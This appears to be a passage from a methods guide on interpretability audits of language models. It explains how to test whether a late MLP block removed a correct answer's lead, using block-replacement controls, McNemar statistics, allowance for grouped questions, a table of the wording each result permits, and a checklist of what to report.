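The next step is to find out whether a late part of the network removed the correct answer's lead. Raising the answer's support or copying a late state from a successful phrasing can't show this, because either edit may itself supply the answer.

A better test is to replace one late block's output at the last position with its average over other questions about the same relation. For a question about Canada, the average comes from questions about other countries, so it holds no information specific to Canada. If "Ottawa" then scores above the decoys again, the evidence for it must have come from elsewhere in the failing run.

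The researcher uses a separate set of failures to choose the block where the correct answer's lead falls most. Suppose this is the MLP in layer 30. Replacing its output restores the lead in 14 of the 36 cases, while replacing the output of a randomly chosen late block restores it in five. Both replacements restore the lead in three cases, only the first does in 11, and only the second does in two. An exact McNemar test, which compares the last two counts, gives p = 0.02.

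This test also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 11 cases all came from one relation, they would be much weaker evidence. In a patching experiment with 12 pairs of demographic identities and 20 questions per pair, Robbani calculated significance from the 12 pairs rather than the 240 results, because questions within a pair share the same identities. A researcher who tries several blocks also has to correct for the number of tests. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can make that correction and resample whole groups.

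A positive result would mean that the MLP's output contributed to the loss on these questions. The researcher also has to count the right answers that the edit breaks, because a positive result wouldn't mean that the MLP is faulty. Even if "Ottawa" regains its lead over the eight decoys, the model may not print it, so the researcher has to count the corrected full answers separately.

As a further control, the researcher needs to make the same replacement in failures where the correct answer was never readable and also scores below its decoys at the output. If the correct answer then outscores them just as often in these cases, the edit may be favouring common answers, and it provides no evidence about the earlier reading.

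A null result would be hard to interpret. The loss might be spread over several blocks, or a later block might compensate for the edit. The group may also contain too few answers that really lost a lead. If only nine of the 36 did and the edit restored half of them, it would restore four or five, about as many as the random block did. The researcher could report that the test found no effect of this MLP, but not that the correct answer was absent.

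### Wording that the results allow

The same output can support different claims depending on the tests. In the table, a "lead" means a higher score than all eight decoys.

| Output | Test results | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| Comma or "the" | The model continues to the correct answer | The model answered correctly after a non-answer token. |
| Comma or "the" | The model continues to a wrong answer | The model gave a near-miss after a non-answer token. |
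| Comma | No answer follows; the correct answer leads at an intermediate layer and at the output | The correct answer scored above the decoys, but the comma scored higher. |
| "the" | No answer follows; the correct answer leads at an intermediate layer but not at the output | The correct answer lost its lead before the output. The cause is unknown. |
| Near-miss | The correct answer leads at an intermediate layer and at the output | The correct answer scored above the decoys but below the printed answer. |
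| Near-miss | The lead disappears before the output; no causal test | The probe found evidence for the correct answer at an intermediate layer, but the answer did not lead at the output. |
| Near-miss | The lead disappears; replacing one block restores it more often than the controls do | That block contributed to the loss in this group of failures. |
| Near-miss | The lead disappears; replacing the block has no clear effect | The test did not identify a cause. |
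| Any wrong answer | Blank reading; the probe works on questions the model gets right | This probe found no evidence for the correct answer at the layers and position searched. |
| Any wrong answer | Blank reading; the probe also fails on questions the model gets right | No conclusion about the model. |

None of these results supports the claim that the model "knew" the answer. Claims about an intermediate lead are also better made about a group of questions than about a single one. About a third of the 96 passes are due to chance, so the researcher can't be confident that "Ottawa" was present in a particular failure just because the probe flagged it.

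A publishable summary of the audit might read: "With three worked examples in the prompt, a trained probe ranked the correct answer above all eight decoys in 96 of 320 failures (30%, with a range of 22% to 39% after allowing for similarity within relations). A random-label control did so in 12%, which suggests a detectable signal in about 20% of failures. In 60 of the 96, the model's final output also ranked the correct answer above the decoys. In the other 36, replacing the output of one late MLP restored the correct answer's lead in 14 cases, compared with five for a random late block."

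### What to report

Another researcher would need the following details to check that summary:

- The exact prompt, including the worked examples. Ruscio and Thompson acknowledge that the reports from their eight main models didn't keep the identities of the examples, and nobody can reconstruct them from the published totals.
- The token that stands for the correct answer, the accepted alternative names, and any questions left out because a decoy begins with the same token.
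- Every layer and position searched, even those that showed nothing, and how the researcher chose any layer named in the results.
- The reader, what it was trained on, and how well it ranks correct answers on questions the model gets right.
- The controls and their rates on this model: the number and source of the decoys, the random-label probe, the subject-free prompt and the ranking at the output.
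- The unit kept out of training and the unit used for the intervals, with the number of each. Ruscio and Thompson kept their training and test records separate but didn't separate them by subject or question, so the same subject could appear in both. Miller recommends printing the number of groups beside the number of questions.
- The result for each question as well as the totals. In Ruscio and Thompson's eight models, the logit lens and the trained probe agreed on only 25% to 35% of the failures that at least one of them flagged.
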